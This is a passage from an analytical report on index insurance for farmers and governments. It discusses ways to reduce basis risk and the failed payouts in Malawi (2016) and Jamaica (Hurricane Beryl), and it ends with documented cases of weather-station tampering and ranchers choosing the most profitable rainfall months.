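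Leaving out seasons to test a contract is hardest for severe droughts, which matter most. If a ten-year record contains only one severe drought and the designer leaves that year out, the other nine provide little evidence of how much the contract should pay in a drought, but if the designer fits the contract to the drought year, no other drought is left for testing.

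## Can a check on actual losses correct the index?

Even a perfectly fitted index cannot cover a loss that one household suffers alone. Designers have therefore put some measurement of actual losses back into the contract by weighing harvests, auditing disputed cases, examining photographs or relying on what neighbours know. These methods all cost money, and the closer the measurement comes to one household's field, the more that household can influence it.

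### Measuring the area's harvest

In principle an area-yield index has no design risk, but officials estimate the yield by weighing the crop on only a few plots. *The Role of Asymmetric Information in Multi-Peril Picture-Based Crop Insurance* (Ceballos and Kramer, 2021) reports that India's national scheme requires at least four randomly chosen sites in each cluster of villages for every insured crop, and that problems with this process have led to disputes and late payments.

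Four plots are also a small sample. If yields on neighbouring fields have a standard deviation of 40 percent of the average, the mean of four fields has a standard error of 20 percent. In a cluster with a normal harvest, the sample mean would then have about a one-in-six chance of falling below 80 percent of normal.

An index tracks each farm better when its zones are smaller. In *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, Shenoy and Korb estimated how small the zones would have to be for maize in Ghana. They divided the country into tracts 9 km across and used harvest data from 138 districts between 2006 and 2011 to model how yields vary together. In their model, yields in tracts more than about 27 km apart were almost uncorrelated.

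Shenoy and Korb compared this cover with rainfall insurance, which they assumed would leave 67 percent of the variance in yields uninsured. The cover would do as well only if each zone measured at most about 34 km by 34 km, an area with roughly 5,000 maize-growing households. Yields on farms near the edge of a fixed zone follow the zone's average less closely, so centring a zone on each tract raises the limit to 40 km by 40 km, or 7,000 households. They think so many farmers would find it hard to collude.

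The limit of 5,000 may be too strict. Shenoy and Korb cite studies of West Africa and Kenya as finding a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and yields, and they subtract this from one to get the 67 percent. But the share of variance that insurance can remove is at most the square of the correlation, or about 11 percent, which is also what Stigler and Lobell found for simple rainfall indices in Kenya. If rainfall insurance leaves 89 percent of the variance uninsured, the same model allows zones about 70 km across, with more than 20,000 households. The model also treats each tract as a single farm, so either kind of insurance would protect a real farmer less than the model implies.

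### Two triggers for cotton in Mali

Rainfall was a poor basis for insuring cotton in Mali. A feasibility study described in Rural 21's *When rain only tells half the story* found that the years of low rainfall around Koutiala did not match the years when farmers lost their crops. The state cotton company already recorded each grower's production, so insurers could use yields instead, without paying for crop cuts.

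Elabed and her co-authors describe the resulting contract in I4 (2014), a brief from the research programme Index Insurance Innovation Initiative. They first proposed paying on the average yield of a zone of about ten villages. Village leaders objected that one village could have a terrible harvest while the zone's was nearly normal, and asked for payouts based on each village's own yield. The researchers doubted that any insurer would agree. A village cooperative has only 20 to 30 members, many of them related, who could under-report their harvest together or sell their fertiliser and let the crop suffer.

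To solve this, they proposed a contract with two triggers. The insurer pays a village only if the village's own yield falls below 750 kg per hectare and the zone's average is below 900 kg. A village that harvests 600 kg per hectare receives a payout if the zone averages 850 kg, because a poor season nearby makes an honest loss plausible, but it receives nothing if the zone averages 1,000 kg.

With a single trigger at zone level, villages with low yields would have gone unpaid 45 percent of the time. Two triggers cut this to 7 percent at the same premium. Since the insurer no longer pays villages that had good harvests, it can afford a more generous trigger for the zone.

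The 7 percent applies to villages, so it leaves out farmers whose crops fail while their neighbours do well. A village that alone suffers hail or locusts can still fail the zone test. A village could also collude in a season when the zone's average was already below 900 kg. In *The Economics of Contract Quality*, Carter describes a variant that checks two randomly chosen neighbouring villages instead of the whole zone, which would take fewer measurements where no company keeps records.

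In 2011 the researchers and their partners offered the contract to 58 cooperatives at 50 to 100 percent of the fair premium, and 16 bought it. Simulations in *Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* had suggested demand would be about 40 percent higher than for a single-trigger contract at the same price, but I4 reports that sales were well below the prediction. To keep the price equal across villages, the designers had set village triggers ranging from 264 to 913 kg, so some villages needed a far worse harvest than others to qualify.

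A military coup in March 2012 cut the pilot short, and the project moved to Burkina Faso. *The Spillover Impact of Index Insurance on Agricultural Investment by Cotton Farmers*, by Stoeffler, Carter and colleagues, evaluates cotton insurance there in a randomised trial. Insurance had no effect on cotton growing, but insured farmers invested more in their other farm activities.

### Audits on request

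Farmers usually know that a crop has failed before the insurer does, so the insurer can inspect only when a farmer asks. Suppose the index triggers no payout for 100 insured farmers in a season when ten of them have each lost a crop worth $100. An inspection costs $20. If it confirms the loss, the farmer receives $100; otherwise the farmer pays a $20 fee.

| Who gets an inspection | Inspections | Cost | Fees collected | Net cost per insured farmer |
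|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | $2,000 | $0 | $20 |
| The ten farmers with losses | 10 | $200 | $0 | $2 |
| Those ten and five without losses | 15 | $300 | $100 | $2 |

The insurer finds the same ten losses and pays the same $1,000 in claims either way. Inspecting everyone costs ten times as much as inspecting only those who file claims, because 90 of the visits go to farmers who already know they have nothing to claim. Visits to scattered farms may cost more each, but even at $40 per visit, ten would total only $400.

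The saving depends on the fee. Without it, a farmer with a healthy crop could ask for an inspection at no risk, hoping for a mistake, and if all 100 did so, the cost would return to $2,000. With the fee, a farmer who puts the chance of success at π expects to gain from asking only if 100π > 20(1 − π), or π > 1/6. Most farmers with dead crops would expect better odds than that, but most with healthy crops would not.

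But a farmer who has just lost a crop may not have $20 to risk. If two of the ten don't request an inspection, their losses remain uncompensated. If an inspector wrongly rejects an honest request, the farmer loses the crop, the premium and the fee, which is worse than the worst outcome under the index alone. Inspecting individual farms also brings back moral hazard, since a farmer who neglects a field could request an inspection and collect a payout.

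Insurers can limit this problem by auditing an area's average yield instead. Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, simulated such a contract using yields that 323 rice farmers in northeastern Tanzania recalled for 2003 to 2012. A satellite index sets the initial payout. If farmers believe the area's loss exceeds the payout by more than a set margin, they can request a crop cut. If the crop cut shows a larger loss than the index predicted, the insurer pays for the audit and bases the payout on the measured yield. Otherwise the farmers pay for the audit.

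The satellite index explained 42 percent of the variation in the zones' yields. It usually detected a bad season but underestimated how bad it was. In the four cases where a zone lost more than a quarter of its normal harvest, the index never predicted a loss of more than a fifth. One possible reason is that rice plants short of water produce less grain while their leaves stay green. With a margin of 15 percent of normal yield, audits would have led to full compensation for the area-wide losses in the two worst cases.

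Flatnes and colleagues estimated how many farmers would benefit from each contract, assuming moderate risk aversion and an audit cost of 2 percent of the sum insured, or about a third of the fair premium. Satellite cover with audits would benefit 36 percent of farmers, satellite cover alone 27 percent, and an area-yield contract with yields measured every season 16 percent. Measuring yields every season gives the best protection, but most farmers in the simulation would not find it worth the cost.

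The margin matters because audits over small shortfalls can cost more than they are worth. When an audit cost roughly 30 to 80 percent of the premium, the best margin was 15 to 20 percent. If farmers could request an audit over any shortfall, they could end up worse off than with no audits.

The simulation assumes that farmers know their area's average yield exactly, which real farmers do not. Audits on request also leave unneeded payouts in place, because farmers who receive them have no reason to request an audit. Nor do audits do much to reduce idiosyncratic risk. Even if the insurer measured the area's yield every season, a farmer would receive on average only 19 percent of a normal harvest after a total loss, net of the premium. Satellite cover alone would provide 7 percent, and adding audits would bring this close to 19.

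Insurers have put audit rules into real contracts in Mozambique and Tanzania and added the expected cost of the extra payouts to the premium, according to MRR Innovation Lab's *Innovations in Index Insurance*. The lab's *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails* describes a contract that pays when estimated yields fall below 60 percent of their historical average. The researchers expected the index to miss 13 percent of severe losses. Farmers who believe it has missed such a loss can text the company, which must carry out an audit if more than 30 percent of farmers complain. This rule needs no fee, but the company need not check if a drought ruins the whole area and only a quarter of the farmers send a message.

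Someone other than the farmers can also request the audit. The climate research institute IRI (2023) proposed this for Zambia, whose government has run an index insurance programme since the 2017/18 season. Officials would measure yields in districts where the weather index had triggered no payout but government extension officers, who advise farmers, had reported conditions much worse than average.

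The rule would have selected 25 districts, about a fifth of the total, based on reports from more than 300 officers in 2021/22. Only about half of those districts had yields low enough for a payout, so officers' reports can be unfounded even when the officers have no claim to make. IRI estimated that audits would raise total claims by about 25 percent and increase the share of farmers' reported risks that the insurance covered from about 30 percent to between 50 and 60 percent. Farmers might still wait a long time, because results from a full national yield survey can arrive four to five months after harvest.

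Audits also produce loss records, which insurers rarely have. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, describes limited verification of whether products work for farmers as the central problem in this market. But audits on request happen only where someone suspects a missed loss, so an insurer that judged its index by these audits alone would overestimate how often the index fails.

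### Photographs of the field

Photographs let an insurer examine each field without sending anyone to it. In the winter of 2016–17, researchers and the insurer HDFC Ergo tried this with wheat farmers in Punjab and Haryana in northern India. Each farmer used a smartphone app to photograph a plot from the same spot several times a week until harvest. The app recorded the location and displayed a faint copy of the first picture so that the farmer could line up the later ones. At the end of the season, agronomists estimated the damage from each series of pictures without seeing the farmer's name or village. Losses above 20 percent qualified for a payout.

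*Picture-based crop insurance* (Ceballos, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 475 of the 592 farmers who learned to use the app sent at least one valid picture. The app often crashed, and location checks meant to prevent tampering stopped honest farmers from taking pictures early in the season. In 2017 the researchers therefore lowered the number of pictures required for a loss assessment to two.

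Researchers studying a pilot of picture-based insurance compared payouts with harvests that they had cut and weighed. Farmers who qualified for a weather-index payout had practically the same average yield as those who did not, at 19.8 quintals (100 kg each) per acre. Photographs of the crops matched the harvests more closely. Yields averaged 20.2 quintals per acre for farmers whose pictures showed losses of up to 20 percent, 18.2 for losses of 20 to 50 percent, and 10.0 for larger losses. An earlier paper on the pilot, *The feasibility of Picture-Based Insurance (PBI)* by Ceballos, Kramer and Robles (2019), likewise concluded that photographs could reduce missed losses.

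The photographs seem better at detecting disasters than at measuring moderate damage, since farmers in the middle group harvested only about 10 percent less than those with little or no damage. About 9 percent of farmers qualified for a photo payout, so the averages for the damaged groups come from few fields.

Photo cover makes payouts depend on the farmer's own crop, so it could bring back moral hazard. To test this, the researchers gave every participant free weather insurance and added free photo cover in half of the villages. Farmers with photo cover used about as much fertiliser, pesticide and labour as the others, and their yields were not significantly lower. But the estimate doesn't rule out yields up to about 8 percent lower, and more than half of the comparison group mistakenly believed they had photo cover too. Adjusting for this mistake gave similar results. Even so, free cover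 on one acre for one season is a weak test of whether farmers would cheat. Ceballos and Kramer also found no sign that farmers chose their riskiest plots to insure.

In an auction with 100 of the most active participants, farmers offered an average of 316 rupees to add photo cover to weather insurance, less than half the insurer's price of 660. Ceballos and colleagues consider that price an upper bound because it included an extra margin for the lack of past data.

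A later randomised trial in Haryana was less encouraging. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, only about 22 percent of eligible farmers agreed to send pictures, even in return for free insurance or cash. Few qualified for payouts, and those who did waited a long time for the money. The trial improved farmers' views of insurance but had little or no effect on their well-being or on how much they spent on their crops. The researchers concluded that insurers might find photographs useful, but saw little case for spending public money on them.

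### Paying for the losses an index misses

Clarke proposed combining an index contract with "gap insurance", which pays when the index misses a loss. The gap insurance might not need to pay much. In the earlier example of half cover, a missed loss left the farmer with $29.17 instead of $50 because of the $20.83 premium.

Suppose the insurer refunds the whole premium after a missed loss and prices the refund at the same multiple of 1.25. The premium rises to about $24.2, and the farmer's lowest possible wealth returns to $50. The most cautious buyers should then insure the whole loss.

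The extra $3.4 does not include the cost of finding out who had a loss that the index missed. Clarke doubted that a formal insurer could provide gap cover cheaply. Flatnes and colleagues describe a pilot in Ethiopia that kept the cost down by using crop cuts to measure average yields. It paid if the average fell below a threshold, even when the main index had not triggered. This covers losses that the whole area shares but misses those of a single household. For individual losses, Clarke suggested local groups, whose members can find out cheaply whose crop has failed.

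### Sharing what remains within a group

If all the households in an area share their losses and payouts equally, their departures from the area's average cancel out, and each household's uninsured loss changes from L − I to L̄ − I. Pooling therefore removes the idiosyncratic risk but leaves the design risk. The group can help a member whose field alone was flooded, but no member has money to spare when the index misses a drought that ruined everyone's crop.

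A group and an index can therefore complement each other. The index pays out after shared losses, and the group passes the money to the members who need it most. Mobarak and Rosenzweig's experiment in rural India, which Flatnes and colleagues cite, supports this, because informal risk sharing partly offset the effect of basis risk on demand.

Niakh, Bassière and colleagues (2025), in *Peer-to-Peer Basis Risk Management for Renewable Production Parametric Insurance*, propose a formal version for solar farms. The insurer pays each farm the average loss expected at that index reading. The farms then add up the differences between their actual losses and their payouts, and each bears a share of the total:

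farm's share = total difference × (variance of its own difference ÷ sum of all the variances)

Suppose three farms have variances of 100, 100 and 200. One day the first is short by $60, the second has received $30 too much, and the third is short by $10, so the total shortfall is $40. Under the rule, they bear $10, $10 and $20 of it. The first farm therefore receives $50 from the pool, the second pays in $40 and the third pays in $10. The second farm has to give up its $30 windfall and another $10, so the pool needs a contract that members cannot abandon on such days.

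The method relies on the differences being independent once the index is known. If 50 similar farms each have a difference with a standard deviation of $10, sharing the differences equally cuts the standard deviation to about $1.40 per farm. But if the differences have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to about $5.60, and adding more farms would barely reduce it further. Neighbouring farms would have this problem if the same pest or badly timed rain damaged their crops.

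Niakh and colleagues simulated production at 50 German solar farms and found that index insurance and the sharing together reduced the volatility of losses by 55 percent. Solar farms have meters that record their output, but a group of farmers would need some way to agree on what each had lost. The pool shares differences only when the index has triggered, so a producer who has a loss without a trigger receives nothing from the insurer or the other members.

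## What happened when national policies did not pay?

Malawi's government insured the country against drought for the 2015/16 season, and Jamaica's government bought hurricane cover in 2024. A disaster followed in both countries, and neither policy paid, though for different reasons.

### Malawi's drought and the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, has sold drought insurance to governments since 2014. Its index comes from Africa RiskView, a computer model that compares satellite rainfall data for each ten-day period with the water a typical crop needs at that stage. The model uses any shortage, along with fixed data on household vulnerability, to estimate how many people are affected and then the cost of helping them.

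Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, the policy would pay if the modelled cost exceeded $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people at about $42 each. Reeves calculates that it would then pay about 27 percent of the excess, up to $30 million.

Severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May a national committee that included United Nations agencies estimated that 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, would need food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, and the policy paid nothing. The model placed all of these people in two central districts, but the committee's field studies found that the south was worst affected.

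ARC then looked for the error. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), the satellite rainfall agreed with readings from Malawi's gauges, and the model had worked as expected with the settings Malawi had chosen. But those settings assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Household surveys done with researchers from a Malawian university showed that many farmers had switched to 90-day varieties. Reeves puts these at 60 percent of the maize planted. A 90-day crop has little time to recover from a dry spell, while slower-growing maize can still benefit from rain that comes afterward.

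The estimate rose to 2 million people when the model used the new crop. ARC amended the policy and announced in November that it would pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency declaration. Malawi had planned on a payout in May and food distribution by August.

### Was the model sound?

ARC concluded that its modelling engine was robust and that the data about the crop were wrong. Reeves called the model a "black box" that needed too many assumptions and that few outsiders could check. The distinction between engine and inputs matters to whoever has to repair the model, but a government buys insurance that relies on both.

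A later World Bank note, *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis* (Bavandi, 2017), tested at ARC's request how much the model's output depends on its settings. Bavandi changed the settings one at a time and then in combination, and recalculated the losses for each year since the 1980s. In Malawi's years of large losses, the length of the crop's growing cycle mattered more than any other setting.

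The modelled cost in those years averaged $78 million. Bavandi tried different combinations of settings, including some unlikely ones, and the estimate stayed within about $50 million of its usual value only two-thirds of the time. Under the terms of the 2015/16 policy, a modelled cost of $78 million would lead to a payout of about $5 million. A cost of $28 million would lead to no payout, and a cost of $128 million would lead to a payout of almost $19 million.

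The errors can also go in either direction. Shortening the growing cycle to 90 days, along with a few other changes, lowered the estimate by $60 million in one year and raised it by $240 million in another. An insurer therefore can't protect buyers from an outdated crop assumption just by adding a safety margin. The five-day study gave only orders of magnitude, and it tested how stable the estimates were, not whether they matched real losses.

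ARC's interim analysis, which Reeves obtained, suggested that the mistake arose because the designers had focused on matching past droughts. The model could have been right about those droughts and still wrong about 2016, because farmers had since changed what they planted. This differs from overfitting, where the match to past data is a coincidence.

### The people the corrected model left out

Correcting the crop closed only about 30 percent of the gap between the model and the national assessment, and the other 4.5 million people are harder to explain. The assessment counted everyone who would need food, for whatever reason. The model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's low rainfall, so it left out people who were hungry because of floods or pests, or because they had not recovered from the previous year, when 2.8 million Malawians were short of food. It also did not account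 for the price of maize, which by May was more than 60 percent above its three-year average for that time of year.

Some of the remaining gap may still have been due to error. The model did not account for that season's high temperatures, which dry out crops faster. It also defined normal rainfall by the previous five seasons, most of which were drier than the long-run average, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry in the original calculation. Reeves could find no public breakdown of the estimate, and without one we cannot tell how many of the 4.5 million the policy was never meant to cover.

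Even the maximum payout of $30 million would have covered less than 8 percent of the $395 million that the government and the United Nations estimated the response would cost. African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017) explains that the insurance is meant to fund only part of a response, early enough to stop a drought from becoming a crisis. Because the money was meant to arrive early, a delay of eight months past the planned date did serious damage.

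Reeves also argued that the policy would have been poor value even if it had worked. Malawi had chosen cover that should pay out about once in five years. In a cost-benefit study commissioned by ARC, Clarke and Hill found that, at a premium multiple m of 1.5, a policy that paid out more often than once in six years was worth less to a country than the premium in cash. A later estimate put m at about 2. None of the officials and experts Reeves interviewed in Malawi would have chosen to renew the policy, and the government did not buy cover for the next season.

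An earlier four-year scheme in Malawi used a single drought index for the whole country. It never paid despite droughts, because good rain in one region always kept the national average above the threshold. Officials told Reeves that this was why they had wanted separate cover for each region from ARC. ARC says the subject came up but nobody discussed it thoroughly.

### Hurricane Beryl and Jamaica's bond

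Jamaica's policy was backed by a catastrophe bond, in which investors take the place of an insurance company. They hand over money at the start and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. The World Bank arranged a $185 million bond for Jamaica in 2021, and donors paid the premiums. A $150 million bond replaced it in April 2024 and was due to cover four hurricane seasons. Jamaica paid the premiums for this second bond, at a price about 60 percent higher per dollar of cover.

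*World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) describes how the trigger worked. A grid divided the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for the storm's central air pressure. The bond paid out if the storm's centre crossed a box with central pressure at or below that box's threshold. The smallest payout was 30 percent of the bond, or $45 million, and lower pressure brought a larger one.

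In early July 2024, the centre of Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica. It crossed some of the boxes, but its pressure was too high in all of them to trigger a payment. In *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, Meenan calculated that the bond would have paid if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) quotes a researcher at Moody's, the risk-modelling and ratings company, who said the pressure missed the threshold by only one or two millibars in one or two boxes.

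Ahmed and Rambarran, writing for the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change, objected that the "hard and specific" conditions protected investors at Jamaica's expense. They proposed adding softer triggers, such as a declared state of emergency. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) points out that the 2021 bond had also paid nothing after damaging storms in 2021 and 2022. One World Bank official told Fortune that the parameter is the main term of the bond, not fine print. Bank officials also replied that these bonds are for rare disasters and that cover which pays more often costs more.

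The officials were describing something like a deductible, the part of a loss that a policyholder agrees to cover before insurance pays. The evidence on damage supports them. The bond's designers expected it to pay about once in 42 years. Beryl cost Jamaica roughly $200 million, or 1.1 percent of GDP, and Meenan ranks it the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to GDP. If losses this large came once in 42 years, the chance of five or more in 25 years would be below one in 2,000. A payout for Beryl would therefore have been unneeded, judged by the disasters the bond was meant to cover.

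The case still shows two weaknesses in the trigger. First, pressure and location are a rough guide to a storm's cost. Beryl came close to a threshold that storms should reach once in 42 years, but it did the kind of damage that occurs about once in five. Second, the smallest payout was $45 million, so a difference of one millibar could determine whether the policy paid that amount or nothing.

Meenan's two other reasons for thinking that the trigger worked are weaker. One is that the government did not seem to expect a payout. According to Artemis, a news service for the catastrophe bond market, the finance minister said that the country's instruments were not designed so that every storm would trigger all of them. The other is that Jamaica had enough money from other sources, which shows that its overall plan was adequate but not that the bond's trigger was accurate.

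Beryl cost Jamaica's government between $85 million and $200 million. The Caribbean insurance pool CCRIF paid $26.9 million under the country's hurricane and heavy-rain policies, between 13 and 32 percent of that cost. Jamaica also had its own reserves and a $207 million credit line from the Inter-American Development Bank, which it apparently did not use. Such a loan provides cash quickly, but the country has to repay it.

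### Hurricane Melissa and the 2026 bond

Melissa, the most powerful hurricane on record to strike Jamaica, made landfall in October 2025. Nine days later, an outside firm used official data on the storm's path and pressure to confirm that the bond would pay in full (World Bank, 2025). Jamaica had the $150 million by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). Full payouts are rare, and the previous one on a weather-related bond followed Hurricane Ian in 2022 (Insurance Journal, *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa*, 2025).

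CCRIF paid another $92 million, its largest combined payout to any country, and the government asked to draw on a World Bank credit line of up to $84 million, according to ReliefWeb's *When the Storm Hits, Cash is not a Constraint*. Melissa showed that the bond could pay quickly after an extreme storm, but not whether the thresholds were right for storms like Beryl, because Melissa would have met much stricter ones.

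In May 2026 the World Bank issued a new bond that gave Jamaica $200 million of cover for four seasons. *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (World Bank, 2026) describes the same kind of trigger as before, with 19 boxes, a pressure threshold in each and a minimum payout of 30 percent. Jamaica did not get the softer triggers that the V20 report had proposed, but the estimated chance of a payout in any year rose from 2.34 percent to 3.86 percent, or about once in 26 years.

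That increase in probability could come from higher pressure thresholds, which would make the new trigger looser, or from a model that predicts more intense storms near Jamaica. The World Bank used a different modelling firm for the 2026 bond.

The new cover looks cheaper relative to its expected payout. Investors receive a margin of 6.75 percent a year against an expected loss of 2.48 percent, so m is about 2.7 before other costs. For the 2024 bond, the margin was 7 percent and the expected loss was at most 2.34 percent, so m was at least 3. Multiples this high would rule out most of the crop contracts described earlier. But with a payout only once in 26 years, Clarke's limit on m would be about 13, even if the index missed half of all catastrophes.

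### Correcting a policy after the event

One test of whether an unpaid loss was an error is whether the buyer and the insurer would have written the contract differently had they known the facts that existed when they signed it. Malawi and ARC would have, because farmers had already switched maize varieties. Jamaica and the World Bank had not missed any such fact when they signed the contract that did not pay after Hurricane Beryl.

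| Reason for no payout | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale assumption | Slow-growing maize in Malawi's model | Check the inputs before each season |
| Threshold narrowly missed | Beryl's air pressure | Pay more for a looser trigger, or hold reserves for smaller disasters |
| Loss never covered | Hunger in Malawi caused by food prices or earlier floods | Buy other cover or use other funds |

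The only good reason to revise a policy afterwards is that one of its assumptions was out of date. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior Malawian official said that ARC's staff had refused to review the decision and that the government had to take its case to the board. A newspaper reported in September that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half of the final amount. ARC denied any negotiation and said that the parties had only agreed to change the crop. Because ARC had no rule fixed in advance, outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected the policy or negotiated a payout.

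The German government, one of ARC's main funders, opposed any precedent for negotiating payouts after a policy's conditions had not been met. Like audits on request, reviews would probably only add payouts. If a policy should pay once in five years, and reviews add a payout of the same size in one more season out of 20, the expected payout rises by a quarter, and the premium rises by the same proportion if m is unchanged. Uncertainty could raise the price further. One investor in Jamaica's bond told Fortune that it liked this kind of trigger because it leaves little doubt after a disaster.

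A contract could allow a narrower kind of correction by listing the facts that can be challenged, such as which varieties farmers planted, and specifying who will check them and by what date. Corrections would have to apply whether they raised or lowered the payout, so a government might sometimes lose a payout it was expecting.

African Risk Capacity (ARC) added checks before the insured season. ARC's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) introduced routine sensitivity tests and a checklist that a country must complete before it can buy insurance. It also moved the start date for southern and eastern African policies to October, which gave countries more time to update their data. Under ARC's *Africa RiskView Customisation Review* (2018), outside experts examine each country's model settings. The settings must reflect current farming, even if the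 model then reproduces past droughts less well. The experts' advice is not binding, but the insurer sees it before issuing a policy.

Malawi later bought cover again, and a payout in 2022 gave households maize or cash for one to three months, according to African Risk Capacity's *Process Evaluation to Help Countries Improve Their Operational Plan and Implementation* (2024). AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* reported that the country received that sum in August 2024, after another El Niño drought. The money came about five months earlier in the year-long hungry period than the 2017 payment had. However, a payout alone does not show how closely the model's estimate matched the number of people in need.

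## Can policyholders manipulate or exploit an index?

In Malawi and Jamaica, the policies failed to pay without anyone trying to cheat. Index insurance has a reputation for being hard to cheat because farmers cannot change the weather. According to Maples, Brorsen and Biermacher (2015), the US pasture programme described earlier bases its payments on rainfall partly to avoid moral hazard.

A rancher cannot trigger a payout by neglecting the pasture, because the contract pays on an instrument reading, but someone could tamper with the instrument. The US programme also lets ranchers choose which months count, so they can profit from the index without tampering.

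### Tampering with weather stations

Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers of Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges in the southeast of the state to make rainfall look low. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached and tipped over the bucket that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid an agricultural disc blade over a gauge in the town of Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather agency.

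Both men pleaded guilty. Jagers received six months in prison and Esch two, and the court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. A whistleblower had filed a civil case in 2020, about three years after the tampering ended, but died before the case was over. The whistleblower's estate was due about $500,000.

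The US pasture programme estimates rainfall in grid cells about 17 miles across by interpolating between stations, so the effect of blocking one gauge depends on how many others are nearby. If an estimate gives equal weight to n gauges and rainfall is at its normal level, completely blocking one gauge would lower the index from 100 to 100 × (1 − 1/n). With three gauges, the index would drop to 67. A rancher with 90 percent cover would get a payout whenever n is below ten. Every other rancher in the cell with the same cover would also get a payout, so honest neighbours would have little reason to complain.

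The USDA Risk Management Agency (2024), which runs the programme, does not alter NOAA's rainfall data, and the policy treats them as "conclusively presumed to be accurate". This rule stops either side from disputing the figures after a bad season, but it also means a false reading is treated as accurate unless NOAA catches it.

Indian officials suspected tampering when a rain gauge in the Ahmednagar district of Maharashtra recorded medium to heavy rain from 28 August to 2 September, but the weather station's other readings did not fit such weather. According to Deccan Herald's *CCTVs to monitor automatic weather stations in Maharashtra to prevent tampering*, officials concluded that someone had tampered with the gauge to trigger payments for excess rain, and the police opened a case. In Jalgaon in 2019, there were three reports of people putting blocks of ice on instruments to lower the temperature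 reading. The state planned to install nearly 2,092 cameras to monitor weather stations.

Other alleged frauds in the same state involved insuring nonexistent crops rather than tampering with instruments. Bima Bazaar's *Alarm bells as crop insurance claimed on fake farms, orchards in Maharashtra* (2023) describes such claims for vineyards and orchards under the weather-based scheme. Insurers can settle an index claim without visiting the field, so a policy on an imaginary orchard pays the same as one on a real orchard. The central government ordered physical checks of all the crops registered under the scheme in Maharashtra.

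### Steering the harvest sample

An area-yield index is more exposed to manipulation than one based on a rain gauge, because officials have to measure yields in farmers' fields with farmers watching. India's national scheme tries to remove human choice from the measurement. On each randomly chosen plot, an app sets how far into the field the surveyors mark out a square. They cut and weigh the crop inside it, then upload the location and at least four photographs. One official explained that without this system he could pick a friend's plot and exaggerate the damage.

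In 2018, van de Meerendonk followed insurers' claim adjusters in Beed, another district of Maharashtra, and found that the system left plenty of room for choice in practice (*Claiming crisis*, 2024). At one farm, the soybeans were already cut. Bystanders told the farmer's son to gather the bad plants. The adjuster let them collect plants from all over the field, because angry farmers had recently surrounded some insurance workers nearby. The son then posed with a sickle as if he were harvesting.

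In a cotton field, the same adjuster skipped the picking, which would have taken all day. He and the farmer agreed on a likely yield and loaded a sack until its weight roughly matched. When asked what mattered most in these surveys, he said, "The pictures. They have to be correct." Elsewhere, a government officer replaced the selected plot with a strip three metres wide, too narrow for the required ten-metre square.

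His estimates may have been close to the truth, as he believed. Van de Meerendonk's account shows that people at the field could influence the sample, but not that they lowered the measured yields overall. But the scheme averages as few as four samples, so halving one can lower the result by 12.5 percent. If the threshold were 90 percent of normal, that would trigger a payout after a normal harvest.

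Insurers have the opposite incentive. In Deccan Herald's *Chasing the mirage of crop insurance*, a farmer recalls that officials were due to sample his plot but sampled a better one after his crop failed. He says a revenue official told him that the insurer's staff had insisted on plots with higher yields, but this is one man's account of one conversation.

Stronger evidence comes from Churu, a district of Rajasthan, where crops did badly in 2012. ICICI Lombard refused to pay because a private weather company's data showed normal temperature and humidity. But farmers had been copying the readings from that company's stations, and their copies did not match the insurer's data. A government research institute found that its own records agreed with the farmers', and the insurer paid 2.5 billion rupees, according to Down To Earth's *Private weather forecasting agencies are prone to fudging data*.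 Nobody investigated who had changed the figures. The insurer then switched to another weather company. A farmers' leader complained that the new company's stations showed only current readings and stored nothing that farmers could check later.

### Choosing the months that pay best

Ranchers in the US pasture programme can exploit the index without breaking any rules. They can insure up to six non-overlapping two-month periods and choose a productivity factor from 60 to 150 percent, which scales the insured value of each acre. Cho and Brorsen (2021) worked out the best choices for Oklahoma, and Oklahoma State University Extension's *Evaluation of Rainfall-Index Pasture, Rangeland and Forage Crop Insurance Program* turns their results into advice for producers.

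| Choice | For the highest average income | For the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Periods insured | November–December (60%) and January–February (40%) | March–April, May–June and July–August |
| Productivity factor | 150% | 45%, although the minimum allowed is 60% |
| Cover | 90% of normal rainfall | 90% of normal rainfall |

Buying too much cover could undo the benefit of choosing the right months. Producers who chose a productivity factor above 89 percent faced more risk than without insurance. The index had a correlation of 0.95 with rainfall in Oklahoma but was only weakly related to hay yields.

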